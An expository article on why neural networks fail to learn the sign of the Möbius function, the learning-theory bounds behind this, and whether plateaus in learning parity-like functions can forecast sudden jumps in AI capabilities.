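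Regular patterns in the text probably account for much of this success. Every fourth number is a multiple of 4, and no multiple of 4 has the same string as a squarefree number, so earlier strings show where the next multiple of 4 will fall. Multiples of 3 or 5 are harder to locate, but they have more branches than other numbers on average. A network that located the multiples of small primes could rule out most composites without factoring anything. Near 10¹¹, about 30% of the numbers with no prime factor below 70 are prime.

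One of the tests fits this explanation. Any four consecutive integers include a multiple of 4, so there are never four squarefree numbers in a row. When Breccia and colleagues altered the text to include runs of more than three squarefree numbers, the network assigned these runs a much lower probability than real text. This shows that it had learned more than how common each string is, but it only needed a rule with a period of four.

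### A high score on the sign

None of these networks separated μ(n) = +1 from μ(n) = −1 when given n or its remainders as input. A random forest, which takes a majority vote among many decision trees, has reached 94.9% accuracy on the same task for squarefree numbers up to about 4 billion, mostly because of how the data was constructed.

The numbers were not a random sample of squarefree numbers. They were all the products of one to four different primes from the 56 primes up to 263:

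| Prime factors | Numbers in the data | μ(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | −1 |
| 2 | 1,540 | +1 |
| 3 | 27,720 | −1 |
| 4 | 367,290 | +1 |

In this data, 93.0% of the numbers have μ(n) = +1, so always answering +1 is only two percentage points less accurate than the random forest. The forest found 58.7% of the −1 cases, and 66.3% of its −1 answers were right. A neural network with a single hidden neuron reached 78.7% accuracy on the same data, far below the 93.0% from always answering +1.

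The random forest beat the constant guess, but its inputs, n and the remainders of n modulo 4, 9, 25 and 49, revealed much of the answer. The largest product of three primes in the data is 263 × 257 × 251 = 16,965,341, so every larger number in the data has four prime factors and μ(n) = +1. Most of the products of four primes are above this limit.

The remainders make the size of n even more useful because they show whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides it. If n is divisible by 2 and 3 and has only one other prime factor, it is at most 6 × 263, or 1,578. Any larger multiple of 6 in the data must have four prime factors. These shortcuts fail on ordinary squarefree numbers, which can have larger primes or more than four factors. For those numbers, the sign is +1 about half the time, whatever the size of n.

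### The Möbius Challenge

Lowry-Duda ended the 2025 paper with a challenge to train a model that distinguishes μ(n) = +1 from μ(n) = −1 with more than 51% accuracy. The inputs can be anything a computer can calculate from n in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits in n. This rules out supplying the prime factors, because no known method finds them that fast.

The challenge has a loophole for numbers of the size used in these experiments. Fast primality tests exist, so whether n is prime is a permitted input. About 5.7% of the squarefree numbers up to 10¹³ are prime, and all of these have μ(n) = −1. Answering −1 for primes and +1 for the other squarefree numbers is therefore right about 55.7% of the time, and a network could learn this rule from that input alone.

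This advantage shrinks as primes become rarer, and beyond a little over 70 digits it is too small to reach the 51% threshold. The challenge is therefore interesting only for larger numbers, or for a model whose success does not come from primality alone. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have met it in either of these ways. There are also theoretical reasons to expect difficulty. For example, *Arithmetic functions and learning theory* (Burstein, Iosevich and Sant, 2026) has a result on how hard μ(n) is to learn from random examples.

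## Why the sign of the Möbius function should be hard to learn

The networks in these experiments learned something about which numbers are squarefree, but not how to tell μ(n) = +1 from μ(n) = −1. Number theorists would have expected this, because they have long believed that the signs of μ behave like coin flips. In April 2026, two papers turned parts of that belief into theorems about learning.

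### The Möbius randomness principle

If a fair coin decided the sign of μ(n) for every squarefree n, the sum μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(X) would typically have a size of about 0.78√X, since about 61% of the terms are nonzero. The true sums are no larger than this at the following points:

| X | Sum of μ(n) up to X | Typical size for coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | −23 | 78 |
| 10⁵ | −48 | 247 |
| 10⁶ | 212 | 780 |
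| 10⁷ | 1,037 | 2,466 |
| 10⁸ | 1,928 | 7,797 |

The claim that the sum grows no faster than X^(1/2 + ε), for every ε > 0, is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude, written in 17 million lines for the proof assistant Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later, so the square-root bound on sums of μ is now a theorem.

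A sequence can have small partial sums without looking random, as +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on does. The Möbius randomness principle is the broader claim that μ has almost no correlation with any "reasonable" sequence. This term must exclude at least μ itself, which correlates perfectly with μ.

Peter Sarnak proposed a precise version. Suppose a fixed rule T moves a point x around some space, and f(Tⁿx) is a measurement after n moves. The system has zero entropy if, roughly, the number of distinguishable histories grows more slowly than exponentially with their length. Sarnak conjectured that for every such system, the average of μ(n) · f(Tⁿx) over n up to X tends to 0 as X grows. In the simplest case, the space is a single point, so the measurement never changes, and the conjecture is equivalent to the prime number theorem, which gives the approximate number of primes up to X.

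The conjecture does not specify how fast the correlation tends to 0, which is the important question for learning. A correlation of 1/log X tends to 0, but a learner can detect it from a modest number of examples.

Pozdnyakov summarises results with explicit rates that Ben Green and Jean Bourgain proved for functions of the binary digits of n. Green showed that μ has almost no correlation with any function that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute with a fixed number of layers and a limited number of gates. The limit on gates is needed because two layers can compute any function if there are exponentially many gates. Bourgain proved the same for monotone functions, such as a majority vote, whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input digit changes from 0 to 1.

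Neither result covers neural networks, because even a shallow network can compute parity, which is not monotone and which small circuits of fixed depth cannot compute. But both proofs work by bounding the correlation between μ and the parity of any chosen set of binary digits, and a theorem about gradient descent requires these bounds.

### One function and its rotated copies

Pozdnyakov encodes n as either its remainders modulo d different primes or its d digits in a prime base p. Let X be the number of possible encodings, which is the product of the primes for remainders and pᵈ for digits. All integers from 0 to X − 1 are equally likely. The network receives each digit or remainder as a point on a circle. In base 3, for example, the digits 0, 1 and 2 are at 0°, 120° and 240°. In base 2, the two digits are at opposite points, which is the usual ±1 encoding.

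The proof uses the symmetry argument that Abbe and Boix-Adserà introduced for fixed parities, but it rotates these circles instead of reordering the bits. Rotating each circle by a whole number of positions adds a fixed amount to each digit or remainder, with wrap-around, so every valid input becomes another valid input. The rotations preserve the distances and angles between inputs, so training a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights is equivariant under them. To learn μ, the network would also have to be able to learn a randomly chosen rotated copy of μ.

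By the Chinese remainder theorem, adding a fixed amount to each remainder is the same as adding a single number s to n. The copies are therefore the functions μ(n + s), with n + s wrapping around at X, and training would have to work equally well on all of them.

The alignment measures how much a single function h can correlate with many copies at once. Pozdnyakov shows that for these rotations it has a simple formula:

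A(μ) = max over a of |c(a)|²

Here c(a) is the Fourier coefficient of μ for frequency a, meaning its correlation with the wave

χ_a(n) = e^(2πi(a₁n₁/p₁ + … + a_d n_d/p_d))

where nⱼ is the jth digit or remainder, pⱼ is its modulus, and each aⱼ is a whole number below pⱼ. Rotating the inputs multiplies each wave by a number of size 1, so every copy of μ contains the same amount of each wave and differs only in their phases. When we average over all copies, the phases cancel, and the average squared correlation with h is

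sum over a of |c(a)|² · |b(a)|²

where b(a) is the Fourier coefficient of h. Since the average square of h is 1, the terms |b(a)|² add up to 1. The sum is therefore a weighted average of the |c(a)|², and it is largest when h consists only of the strongest wave in μ.

So the learning problem reduces to whether μ correlates with any wave. The waves are parities of sets of digits if the input n is written in base 2, and ordinary periodic waves e^(2πinθ) in n if it is given as remainders.

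### Davenport's bound and the two rates

Harold Davenport answered the question for ordinary waves in 1937. He proved that for every fixed power k there is a constant C_k such that, for all θ,

|sum over n < X of μ(n) · e^(2πinθ)| ≤ C_k · X / (log X)ᵏ

Dividing by X gives the correlation, which therefore shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/log X. For digits, Pozdnyakov extended the work of Green and Bourgain from base 2 to every prime base p, where the largest correlation is below p^(−d^(1/10)) once d is large enough.

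Pozdnyakov puts the alignment into Abbe and Boix-Adserà's bound on the probability that T steps of noisy gradient descent beat a constant output of 0 by at least ε in squared error. Without the step size, which here multiplies the noise as well as the gradient, the bound is

R√(T · A(μ)) / (2τ) + A(μ)/ε

where R is the cap on the gradient and τ is the size of the noise. Suppose that T, R and 1/τ grow no faster than some fixed power of d, and that ε shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/d. The alignment is small enough to overwhelm all of these, so training fails to weakly learn μ, whatever the width or depth of the network. With remainders, the probability of success falls below d^(−k) for every fixed k. With digits, it falls below e^(−c·d^(1/10)) for some positive constant c.

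The theorem is specifically about the sign because it compares squared error with that of an output of 0. A network that recognised every squarefree number but had no information about the sign could do no better than output 0 everywhere. The theorem is therefore compatible with Lowry-Duda's finding that his networks predicted μ² better than chance.

The alignment also limits other methods. A kernel method fits a weighted sum of features that are fixed in advance, and very wide neural networks behave like kernel methods in one limiting case. If a kernel method's features respect the same rotations, it needs at least (1 − δ)/A examples, and at least that many features, to reduce the squared error to a fraction δ of the target's average square. A learner that uses only queries for correlations with the label, answered to within a tolerance τ, succeeds after q queries with probability at most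 (q + 1)A/τ².

All these results are asymptotic, and the proved rate for digits is very weak at practical sizes. For a number with d = 1,000 binary digits, d^(1/10) is about 2, so even if 1,000 digits were enough for the theorem to apply, it would limit the correlation only to about 1/4. Pozdnyakov did not try to improve the exponent 1/10.

Measured correlations are much smaller. Burstein and colleagues computed the sums in Davenport's theorem for X up to 10⁷. The largest was 4.61√X, which at X = 10⁷ is a correlation of about 0.0015. The product of the first eight primes is 9,699,690, so X = 10⁷ corresponds to about eight remainders and an alignment of around 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 10,000 training steps and noise a tenth as large as the gradient cap, the first term of the bound is then about 0.7, which rules out very little. But if the largest correlation stays near 5/√X, the first term for 16 primes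 is less than one in a million.

### What the proof of the generalised hypothesis adds

The ordinary Riemann hypothesis bounds only the sum of μ, which is its correlation with a constant, but the learning theorem requires a bound on μ's correlation with every wave. Waves whose frequency θ is close to a simple fraction a/q are the hardest to bound, because their correlations depend on how μ behaves for each remainder modulo q. Bounding them requires the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions that separate the integers by their remainders. Improving Davenport's theorem would require ruling out Landau–Siegel zeros, which are possible exceptions to this hypothesis.

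Alpöge's proof covers the form of the generalised hypothesis needed here. Sutherland (2026) explains in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the release proves five theorems, including the hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions. It does not cover more general L-functions. The checks Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* found no errors either. They also confirmed a shorter proof of the same five theorems, about 76,000 lines long, that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted on 25 November.

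Pozdnyakov's paper had already listed the stronger bounds that would follow from the hypothesis. The one for remainders comes from a 1991 theorem of Roger Baker and Glyn Harman. Apart from constants, the limits on the largest correlation are now:

| Encoding | Proved without the generalised hypothesis | Proved with it |
|---|---|---|
| Remainders modulo d primes | Below every fixed power of 1/log X | X^(−1/4 + ε), for every ε > 0 |
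| d digits in base p | p^(−d^(1/10)) | p^(−cd/(log d)²), for some constant c |

With remainders, this lowers the bound on the probability that training succeeds with polynomial resources to about X^(−1/4), which is exponentially small in the number of digits of n. When X has 100 digits, the bound is around 10⁻²⁵ times a factor that depends on the training resources. Baker and Harman's bound is probably not tight, because the measured correlations fit a rate of X^(−1/2).

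### Three ways out

Pozdnyakov lists three ways in which a method that learns μ could avoid the theorem.

A different encoding could fall outside the theorem, which covers only remainders modulo many primes or digits in one prime base. It does not cover decimal digits, because 10 is not prime, and it does not cover digits in several bases at once. A theorem for several bases would imply new results about how many primes have digits that satisfy given conditions in all the bases at once. The best current results of this kind handle only two bases.

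The proof also depends on the range of n. Lowry-Duda's numbers went up to only 10¹³, but the product of the 100 primes he used has 220 digits. Rotating the circles would turn almost all of his inputs into remainders of numbers far outside that range, so the distribution of inputs lacks the symmetry that the proof requires. The theorem therefore does not cover his experiments, although his results agree with it.

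To **break the symmetry**, the method has to be able to distinguish the real digits from rotated ones. A transformer with one embedding table for all positions can do this to some extent, because rotating the digits differently at different positions is not equivalent to relabelling the table. If each remainder has its own table with independent random starting values, as in Huang's experiments on recovering a number from its remainders, a rotation only reorders the rows of the tables. Training by noisy gradient descent is then equivariant, so the theorem applies to the transformer too.

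One option is to use a different method, such as stochastic gradient descent on small batches, which preserves information about single examples that the average gradient loses. Abbe and Sandon's construction shows that this can matter a great deal.

Pozdnyakov points out that all three assumptions are easy to avoid. A transformer that reads digits as tokens, learns its own embedding and trains on small batches avoids all three. He still expects that such a network won't learn μ in any meaningful sense, but he bases this prediction on the randomness principle, and no theorem supports it.

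### Why the full parity is a different case

This measure gives no useful bound for the full parity of d bits. Parity is itself one of the waves, so it has a single nonzero Fourier coefficient, of size 1, and its alignment under bit flips is 1. The bound on the probability of success is then larger than 1.

The full parity and μ are therefore hard for opposite reasons. The full parity is a single wave, and ordinary networks fail to learn it because neurons with Gaussian starting weights hardly respond to that wave. Starting weights of ±1 solve this problem. The function μ is spread very thinly over an enormous number of waves, so there is no single wave to prepare the network for. When n is written in binary, the theorem also applies to starting weights that are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, because they are symmetric under bit flips. The weights that make the full parity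 easy to learn therefore cannot make μ learnable by noisy gradient descent.

The two functions are more alike if we change the input. Suppose the network received one bit for each prime, equal to 1 if that prime occurs an odd number of times in n. Then λ(n) would be the full parity of these bits. Pozdnyakov also considers the function λ_S(n), which is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors in a chosen set S, counted with repetition, and −1 if it has an odd number. This is a hidden parity of the same bits.

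For a random S, learning λ_S by noisy gradient descent takes exponential resources. The number of steps times (R/τ)² must reach about √X. This result requires no symmetry assumption and allows digits in several bases at once, because the target is drawn at random from a huge family.

However, λ_S can be much easier for particular sets S. If S contains only the prime 2, then λ_S depends on how many times 2 divides n, which is the number of zeros at the end of its binary form. The function is +1 for all odd numbers and for a third of even ones. Always answering +1 is right two thirds of the time, and using the last digit to answer +1 for odd numbers and −1 for even ones is right five sixths of the time.

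The method stops giving strong bounds when S contains less than half of the primes, each prime p being weighted by log p / p. The average of λ_S then shrinks only as a small power of 1/log X:

| Primes in S | Average of λ_S(n) |
|---|---|
| Only 2 | 1/3 |
| Those ending in 1 (a quarter of all primes) | Shrinks as 1/√(log X) |
| All | Shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/log X |

A nonzero average improves the constant guess, which would not by itself count as learning, but it also makes individual primes informative. Suppose that S consists of the primes ending in 1, and that λ_S has a small positive average m. Multiplying a number by 11 reverses the sign of λ_S, so the average over multiples of 11 is about −m. A network that can recognise these multiples should answer −1 for them and +1 for other numbers, which beats the constant guess by a small but non-negligible margin. Multiplying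 by a small prime in S also reverses the sign of λ, but the average of λ is practically zero, so the reversal gives no information.

In theory, a single training step from random starting weights is enough to weakly learn these easier functions from binary digits, if the weights' distribution and the training settings are suitable. In practice, Pozdnyakov found that transformers did slightly better than trivial accuracy on them but still struggled.

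### The Fourier ratio and the number of examples

Burstein and colleagues approach the question from the number of examples, where Pozdnyakov's result for neural networks limits training steps and precision. They start from the strength of μ at each frequency x between 0 and 1:

F(x) = sum over n ≤ X of μ(n) · e^(−2πinx)

The Fourier ratio is the average of |F(x)| divided by the square root of the average of |F(x)|². It equals 1 if all frequencies are equally strong and is close to 0 if a few dominate. For X = 10⁶, they measured:

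| Sequence | Fourier ratio |
|---|---|
| μ(n) | 0.798 |
| λ(n) | 0.798 |
| Random signs | 0.798 |
| Primes and their powers, weighted and centred | 0.605 |
| Squarefree indicator, centred | 0.158 |

"Centred" means with the average subtracted first. By this measure, μ and λ look exactly like random signs, but the pattern of squarefree numbers has a few strong frequencies, such as the one for multiples of 4.

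The proved bound is much weaker than the measurements. Burstein and colleagues use a theorem of Mayank Pandey and Maksym Radziwiłł to show that the ratio for μ is at least about X^(−1/4 − ε). They also show that the ratio would stay above every negative power of X if all the sums F(x) were at most about X^(1/2 + ε). Assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis gives only X^(3/4 + ε) for these sums, which yields the same lower bound on the ratio as before.

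The next step uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures the size of a hypothesis class, even an infinite one. It is the largest number of inputs to which the functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. If the VC dimension is D, a learner that must succeed for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs needs a number of examples proportional to D.

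Burstein and colleagues consider the class of all ±1 functions on the squarefree integers up to X whose Fourier ratio is above a certain constant. To show that its VC dimension is at least proportional to X, they choose a small fixed fraction of these integers, label them arbitrarily, and label the rest by coin flips. The coin flips spread the function over all frequencies, so for some outcome the ratio is above that constant. Every labelling of the chosen integers therefore occurs in the class. It follows that any learner that keeps its error below 1/4 with probability at least 2/3, for every function in the class, must see at least cX examples for some positive constant c, which is a fixed share of all the integers it could be tested on.

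### A large class is not a hard function

This theorem is much less informative about μ than it may seem. If the threshold is low enough for the class to include μ, the class also contains almost every labelling of the squarefree numbers. The bound applies because most of those labellings have no pattern. A learner that needs to succeed only on μ could ignore the data and output μ, and Burstein and colleagues say that their result does not concern learning μ in isolation. Pozdnyakov's argument avoids this problem because his family consists of copies of μ, and the symmetry of training forces a network that learns one copy to learn the others.

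The Rudin–Shapiro sequence is a good test of whether a large Fourier ratio makes a function hard. Its nth term is +1 or −1 as the block 11 occurs an even or odd number of times in the binary form of n, with overlaps counted:

| n | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
| Blocks 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
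| Term | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

A machine with four states can compute it by reading the digits in order and remembering only the last digit and the current sign. Yet for X = 2ᵈ, none of its frequency sums exceeds √(2X). The average of |F|² is X and is at most √(2X) times the average of |F|, so the average of |F| is at least √(X/2). The Fourier ratio is therefore at least 1/√2 (about 0.71), far above anything proved for μ.

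The VC argument applies equally to functions on all the integers up to X, a class that includes the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, yet that sequence can be learned from far fewer than X examples. Its sign depends on a sum, modulo 2, of products of neighbouring binary digits. A learner could treat every product of two digits as a new bit and solve for the coefficients by Gaussian elimination. For 50-digit binary numbers, this gives 1,276 unknowns, counting the single digits and a constant, so about 1,300 examples would be enough, out of about 10¹⁵ possible inputs.

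Pozdnyakov's measure leads to a different and more useful conclusion about this sequence. When d is even, the sequence's correlation with every parity of the digits has absolute value exactly 2^(−d/2), so its alignment is 2^(−d), the smallest value possible. Noisy gradient descent with the same symmetry therefore cannot weakly learn the sequence from binary digits. A small alignment is evidence that this kind of training will fail, even if a trivial program computes the function.

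### Learning μ and computing μ

With known methods, computing μ(n) is about as hard as factoring n, and nobody had published a polynomial-time factoring method for ordinary computers when the two learning papers appeared in April 2026. The difficulty of factoring might explain why networks fail to learn μ.

Pozdnyakov's theorem does not depend on how hard factoring is. A program that outputs −1 if n is prime and 0 otherwise matches μ on the primes and does no worse than a constant 0 elsewhere, so it lowers the squared error by the share of numbers that are prime, about 1/ln X. This margin shrinks only slightly faster than 1/d, which is enough to count as weak learning. Fast primality tests exist, so a network of polynomial size can represent this program without factoring n, but noisy gradient descent does not find it or anything else that does as well.

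*Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) gives a Lean-checked proof, generated by Claude, that a method without random choices can find the smallest prime factor of N in N^(o(1)) steps, which is eventually fewer than any fixed positive power of N. The previous record was about N^(1/5). No published factoring algorithm runs in polynomial time.

In November, Google released two further AI-written papers on factoring. According to 杨 (2026), in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文*, a Chinese news report, one gives a randomised algorithm with a proved running time of the same form as that of the number field sieve. The sieve is the best practical method, but its running time rests on unproved assumptions. The other paper gives a subexponential bound without randomness. The randomised algorithm never returns a wrong answer, though it may take longer to finish. Cook (2026), in *Las Vegas, Monte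 Carlo, and Integer Factorization*, calls this a Las Vegas algorithm. It is no faster in practice because its running time has a much larger constant.

The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation as of 25 November of that month's rumours of a polynomial-time factoring method, and Newsroom America reported five days later that Anthropic and OpenAI had not commented. It also mentions that an Anthropic engineer had used Claude in September to help factor a 270-digit number, by coordinating computing capacity rather than through a new algorithm.

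If someone finds such a method, networks of reasonable size could compute μ exactly, even for very large n. Pozdnyakov's bounds would stay the same, because they depend only on how weakly μ correlates with waves.

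## Can hard-to-learn functions forecast sudden jumps in ability?

A network that learns a sparse parity does no better than chance for most of its training, then becomes accurate within a short time. If more useful abilities behave the same way, an AI system could be close to gaining one while its test scores show nothing. A theory of which functions are slow to learn might then predict when the jump will come. This argument has four premises:

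1. Some useful abilities contain parts that, like a parity, give no partial credit.
2. The structure of such a part shows roughly how long it will take to learn.
3. Measurements can detect progress during the plateau, before the score moves.
4. The jump is still visible when a benchmark averages many abilities.

Experiments on small models provide some evidence that some abilities allow no partial credit and that sudden jumps in ability can have early warning signs. Estimates of learning time work mainly on artificial tasks, and averaging usually hides the jumps.

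### Jumps that come from the scoring rule

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", such as multi-step reasoning, which small language models lack and which appear suddenly once models pass a certain size or amount of training computation. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness might come from how researchers score the answers. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts this exchange and explains that all-or-nothing scores jump sharply where smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to the correct token, improve steadily with scale.

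Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and only tasks without any mistakes count. The expected score is then p¹⁰:

| Steps wrong | Steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 80% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 78% |

The share of wrong steps halves from each row to the next, so the model improves steadily, but its score rises from almost zero to 60% in three halvings. Anyone who had tracked p, the accuracy per step, would have predicted this rise. Tracking the logarithm of the score would also have worked, because it is ten times the logarithm of p.

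### Why sparse parity is a different case

A smoother score does not help with sparse parity. Until the network has found the relevant bits, it gives each label a probability of about 50% on every string, so its accuracy, its loss and the probability of the correct label are all near chance. Partial progress is visible almost only in the weights, unlike in the ten-step task, where it is visible in the model's output.

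The output does change very slightly. In the earlier example with three blocks of bits, accuracy had reached 50.2% halfway through training. Distinguishing this from 50% takes about 250,000 test strings. With five blocks and weights of the same size, detecting the change would take about 400 million, so using a larger test soon becomes impractical as the number of blocks grows.

Some language benchmarks also show jumps under smoother scores. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models by probability instead of accuracy on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning. On both, scores still stayed flat for a long stretch before they began to rise. This doesn't show that the tasks contain anything like a parity, because another score might have risen earlier.

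Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with published checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The sizes ranged from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all those with 160 million or more parameters did. The ability appeared at different times in different runs, but larger models learned it earlier on average.

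Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. At the same time, some attention heads that had spread their attention almost evenly began to focus on particular tokens. One attended to the previous token and another to the place in the earlier copy that the model had to repeat, and the model needed both heads. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new attention patterns of a few heads into the checkpoint before the jump, that checkpoint gained most of the missing performance.

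A parity is hard to learn because its parts are useful only together, so this is fairly direct evidence of an ability without partial credit. The probability curve is weaker evidence on its own, because a probability that rises from one in a million to one in a thousand looks flat on a linear scale, even though its logarithm has increased a great deal.

An artificial task in the same study avoids this doubt. A one-layer transformer received 16 random bits and had to predict 16 others, each the parity of three of the first 16. The loss itself had long plateaus and sharp drops. The researchers examined one drop closely and found that it came when two attention heads together picked out the three bits that determined one output. When they biased the attention towards the right bits, the transformer learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately.

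These results also link plateaus during training to jumps across model sizes. If every model trains for the same number of steps and the plateau ends sooner in larger models, the ability will seem to appear at a certain size. Training only one model per size will make the threshold look sharper than it is, because at some sizes the result depends on the random start.

But continuing a repeated sequence is a very simple ability. Many useful abilities come with easier examples on which having part of the skill already helps, like the lower terms of a staircase function. A model that writes out intermediate steps can also split a hard function into easy ones. The evidence therefore supports the premise for some components of language models, but it doesn't establish that abilities such as planning or finding software bugs depend on such a component.

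### Estimating how long a plateau will last

For parities on random bits, the function's structure gives a fairly good estimate of learning time. The 16-bit task fits this pattern. Baherwani and colleagues varied how many bits each output depended on, and their transformers always learned the task when that number was very small or very large. Parities over an intermediate number of bits became harder to learn as the strings got longer, and by 32 bits the transformers could not learn them. The number of possible subsets is also largest in the middle. There are 560 ways to choose 3 of 16 bits, 12,870 ways to choose 8 of 16, and about 600 million ways to choose 16 of 32.

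The leap predicts how long a network takes to learn a sum of products. Nobody can calculate it for most language tasks, because nobody can identify the relevant bits and write the task as such a sum. Natural inputs are also far from uniformly random, and even a simple bias in the bits can remove the plateau in learning a parity.

A small error in estimating the leap would also matter, because the conjectured number of steps is proportional to n^(leap − 1). With 1,000 input variables, misjudging the leap by one changes the estimate by a factor of 1,000. The formula also leaves out a constant that depends on the network, which researchers would have to measure. On the 16-bit task, Baherwani and colleagues found that MLP-Mixer, a network without attention, was about ten times as good as a transformer at finding the right pattern.

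A different kind of estimate predicts when real language models will acquire induction, the ability to notice that B followed A earlier in a text and to predict B when A appears again. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes an equation by Aoyama and Wilcox that makes this estimate from the batch size, the context length and statistics of neighbouring words. Howe's measurements on five series of Pythia models agree with the equation. The series share the same batch size and context length, and all of them acquired induction after about 2.1 billion tokens.

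The equation shows that the properties of training can determine when a jump happens, at least for one well-understood mechanism. It does not derive that timing from a function's leap or degree. Neither do Snell and colleagues or Howe, who calibrate their forecasts on measured training runs.

### Warning signs before the jump

Hidden progress in networks that learn parities suggests that researchers could detect an ability before it appears in test scores. To make useful forecasts, they would also have to predict when the ability will appear and avoid predicting abilities that never do.

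Snell and colleagues used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A model that performs at chance when it sees only a few examples in its prompt may do better after fine-tuning. They modelled the score as

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score before the ability appears, and A sets how fast the score rises afterwards. E is the point of emergence, the loss below which the score starts to rise. Fine-tuning on more examples moves E towards weaker models. With D examples, they found that E follows

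E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

They fitted k, α and C to fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave a prediction of when models without fine-tuning would gain the ability. They checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and on all four benchmarks the prediction was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the strongest checkpoints to see how far ahead the method worked:

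| Benchmark | What it tests | Extra training computation before emergence |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

This gives some advance notice, though not much. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's predictions across a factor of 1,000 for tasks on which models had already begun to improve. They also applied their method to a hard programming benchmark on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero, and predicted that the ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters. No model existed to test this prediction.

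It is unclear why fine-tuning works. It might speed up a change that ordinary training would eventually make, or it might bring out something the model has already learned. If the second explanation is right, the method could miss a parity-like part, because fine-tuning would have nothing to bring out until the model had found the whole combination.

Howe instead monitored a component that the ability is known to depend on. Induction in a transformer depends on an earlier attention head that looks at the previous token. Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language with identical settings but different random starts, and raised an alarm when this head passed a fixed threshold. The runs learned induction in almost the same order as their alarms (rank correlation 0.977). The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15% of the training time up to that point.

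A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it mostly detected a jump that had already started. The slight improvement in behaviour before the jump gave no information about when the jump would happen.

Howe also trained networks that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None of them caused a false alarm in the first language. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for another reason, and there the alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible. Requiring both the attention head and an early change in behaviour removed these false alarms, and the combined signal appeared a median of 1,900 steps before the ability.

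The number of steps between alarm and ability changed with the training settings, more than doubling when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size. But the alarm consistently came at around 84% of the time needed to learn the ability, which gives the rule

time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

The rule held in all five runs of a further test with settings Howe had not used before. Under this rule, an alarm after 100 days of training gives about 19 days' warning.

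Howe's experiments on grokking are less encouraging, because the forecaster that best avoided false alarms under normal training stopped giving advance warning when Howe changed how the weights grew. A forecaster is most likely to fail this way when a developer changes the training method, which is also when a warning would be most valuable. Howe's method also requires researchers to know in advance which ability to look for and which component comes before it, and they know neither for most abilities of large models.

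### Many jumps can make one smooth curve

The average of many abilities need not jump, even if each ability arrives abruptly. Eric Michaud and colleagues showed how this can happen with their 2023 quantisation model, which Zhao illustrates with multitask sparse parity. In this problem, some bits of each input identify one of many tasks, and each task is to compute the parity of its own few bits. Some tasks occur much more often than others.

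Suppose the frequency of the kth most common task is proportional to 1/k^(1+α), for some positive α. An unlearned task adds a fixed loss whenever it occurs, and a learned one adds nothing. If every task takes about the same number of its own examples to learn, the network learns the common tasks first, and the training time T needed for n tasks is proportional to n^(1+α). The remaining loss is the combined frequency of all the unlearned tasks, which is roughly proportional to 1/n^α. In terms of T, this is

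remaining loss ∝ T^(−α/(1+α))

Researchers see smooth power laws of this form when they train language models with more data or computation. For α = 1, with the loss at the start set to 100%, the numbers are:

| Tasks learned | Relative training time | Remaining loss | Share of it that the next task removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 10 | 100 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 1.0% |
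| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

The network learns each task in one jump, but by the hundredth task the jumps are too small to notice in the total loss. A smooth loss curve is therefore no evidence that individual abilities improve smoothly, and it can't be used to predict which ability the network will learn next.

Jumps can remain visible after averaging. In Baherwani and colleagues' task, the average loss still had visible steps because there were only 16 parities, all equally important. Benchmark scores would also jump if most of the questions depended on the same missing component. But scores should rise gradually on a benchmark whose questions need many different skills.

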